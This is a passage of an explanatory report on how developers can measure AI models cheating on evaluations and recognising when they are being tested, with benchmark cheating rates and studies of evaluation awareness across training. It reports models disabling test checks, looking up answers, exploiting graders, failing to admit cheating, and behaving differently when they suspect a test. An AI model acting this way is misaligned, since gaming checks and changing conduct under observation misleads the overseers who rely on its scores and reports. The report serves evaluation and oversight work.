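Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, while counting it as success assumes that it could have solved all of them. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. METR would still count any cheating it missed as success, so even the estimate of 11.3 hours could be too high.

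METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. A developer who compares checkpoints should report the score under all three scoring rules. If RL raises the score only when cheating counts as success, the gain came from cheating.

Hamin and Edelman (2025), of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards institute, describe a search for cheating in the centre's old evaluation logs. They count it as cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works in practice. Some models found the solution somewhere they weren't supposed to look, and others exploited a weakness in the automatic grader. The rates are lower limits, because the search may have missed some cases:

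| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of logs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for answers | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Cheating rates below 1% hardly matter for most comparisons, but 4.8% is large enough to explain a moderate gain after RL. Cheating can also affect models unequally, which makes a model that doesn't cheat look worse by comparison. On Cybench, NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task with an answer from the internet, one for o3 and none for the other models.

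NIST describes work that suggests a better way to measure cheating. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve as intended, so any pass was evidence of cheating. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. A developer could run a similar test on checkpoints from before and after RL without having to tell cheating from honest mistakes. The cheating rate on such a test probably overstates how much a model cheats on ordinary tasks, because the model has no other way to pass an impossible one.

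The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempted cheating by every model it tested in its cybersecurity evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. On the impossible benchmarks, more capable models generally cheated more. The tasks were different, so both results may be right, but developers shouldn't assume that a stronger checkpoint will cheat more or less.

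Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. In AISI's tests, models often didn't admit to cheating or mention it in their written reasoning, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts for every capability result it publishes, with help from an automated monitor. NIST reports that CAISI's automated reviewer became more reliable when it had each task's intended solution. Providing solutions takes developers little extra work, since whoever wrote the task usually has one, but they need to keep those solutions away from the models they test.

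Closing the loophole and rerunning the test is better still. When Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Clear rules in the prompt can help too, although AISI found that models sometimes broke explicit rules.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can distort a before-and-after comparison even if the model never cheats. Let a be the share of test responses in which the model suspects a test, u its failure rate when it doesn't, and s its failure rate when it does. The measured failure rate is

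(1 − a)u + as

Suppose a model fails 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 2% of the time when it does. If RL raises the share of evaluation prompts on which it suspects a test from 2% to 20.6%, the measured failure rate falls from 9.8% to 8.4%. The model looks safer, but it behaves as before in each situation, and users would see no improvement.

Those values of a come from an experimental RL run. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during the run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced alignment evaluation results.

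Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, followed an open model through each stage of training. They sampled eight responses to each of 444 safety prompts and used a language model to flag responses whose reasoning mentioned that the prompt might be a test. Supervised tuning raised the rate of these responses, preference training with DPO cut it sharply, and RL with verifiable rewards raised it again, by about 1.5 times on average between the first and last RL checkpoints.

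The training data explain part of this pattern. Among safety prompts used in both supervised tuning and DPO, 21% of the supervised answers mentioned a possible test, compared with 8% of the answers that DPO favoured. The responses from the RL stage aren't public, so nobody outside the project can repeat this analysis for that stage.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar but weaker pattern with prompts from an honesty test. In the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the share of responses with any sign of awareness rose from 0.9% in the base model to 3.4% after supervised tuning, 3.8% after DPO and 6.1% in the final reasoning model. Nearly all the final model's cases were weak or ambiguous, and the 7-billion-parameter version showed no clear rise after supervised tuning. RL can increase voiced awareness, but the size of the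 increase seems to depend on the model and the prompts.

Awareness of being tested may have little effect on safety scores where it is rare. Bharadwaj and Kirk cite an earlier study in which 3% to 6% of responses mentioned a possible test, and the refusal rate for harmful requests was 3 to 18 points higher among those responses. Multiplying these figures suggests that awareness raised the overall refusal rate by roughly 0.1 to 1 point. That may be an overestimate, because some prompts both look like tests and tend to be refused. When Bharadwaj and Kirk compared responses to the same prompt, the effect of awareness varied widely between checkpoints, although RL seemed to increase it overall.

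Awareness of being tested was far more common in a study OpenAI published in November 2026. Infobae reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings while working, and compared the results with similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. All six behaved worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 points, although one would expect the opposite.

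Hsu and Arnesen think this happened because of the models' guesses about the test's purpose. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. The matching between test cases and real ones was approximate, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The result is still a good reason not to assume that awareness of being tested always makes a model look safer.

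A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats voiced awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness. Heidari and colleagues searched the internal activity of six open models for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. They found one in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But how test-like a prompt looked on this internal measure barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

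This doesn't prove that the models recognised every test. Ordinary conversations differ from an honesty benchmark in topic and style, and the internal direction may reflect some of those differences. Pushing the models' activity in that direction did make most of them mention tests more often, which is better evidence that the direction is related to awareness of being tested.

Anthropic also uses internal measurements. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company found signs of awareness influencing a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for not saying whether this influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, since a developer can't correct a safety score using the 43% alone.

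Developers can measure the effect directly by changing how much a prompt looks like a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results tentative, and they cover a single task.

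Running both versions of the prompt before and after RL would show whether training made the model more sensitive to being tested. A small difference between the two versions is harder to interpret. Fable 5.1's behavior may not have depended on whether it was in a test, or it may have already been responding as if it were in one, so the extra line had little effect.

Researchers can also reduce a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some test scenarios. Developers who can only change the prompt can make the task more plausible. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario looked. Removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated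 awareness even in capable models.

More realistic tests help only for a while. OpenAI found that a test environment that seems real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Even a simulation based on real conversations can be recognisable as a test if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

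The best check is therefore a comparison with real use, like the one Hsu and Arnesen made. Developers can take anonymised records of ordinary work, find cases that resemble the items in the panel, and grade both the same way. They can do this before a public release by using sessions from the company's own staff, who usually work with a new model first.
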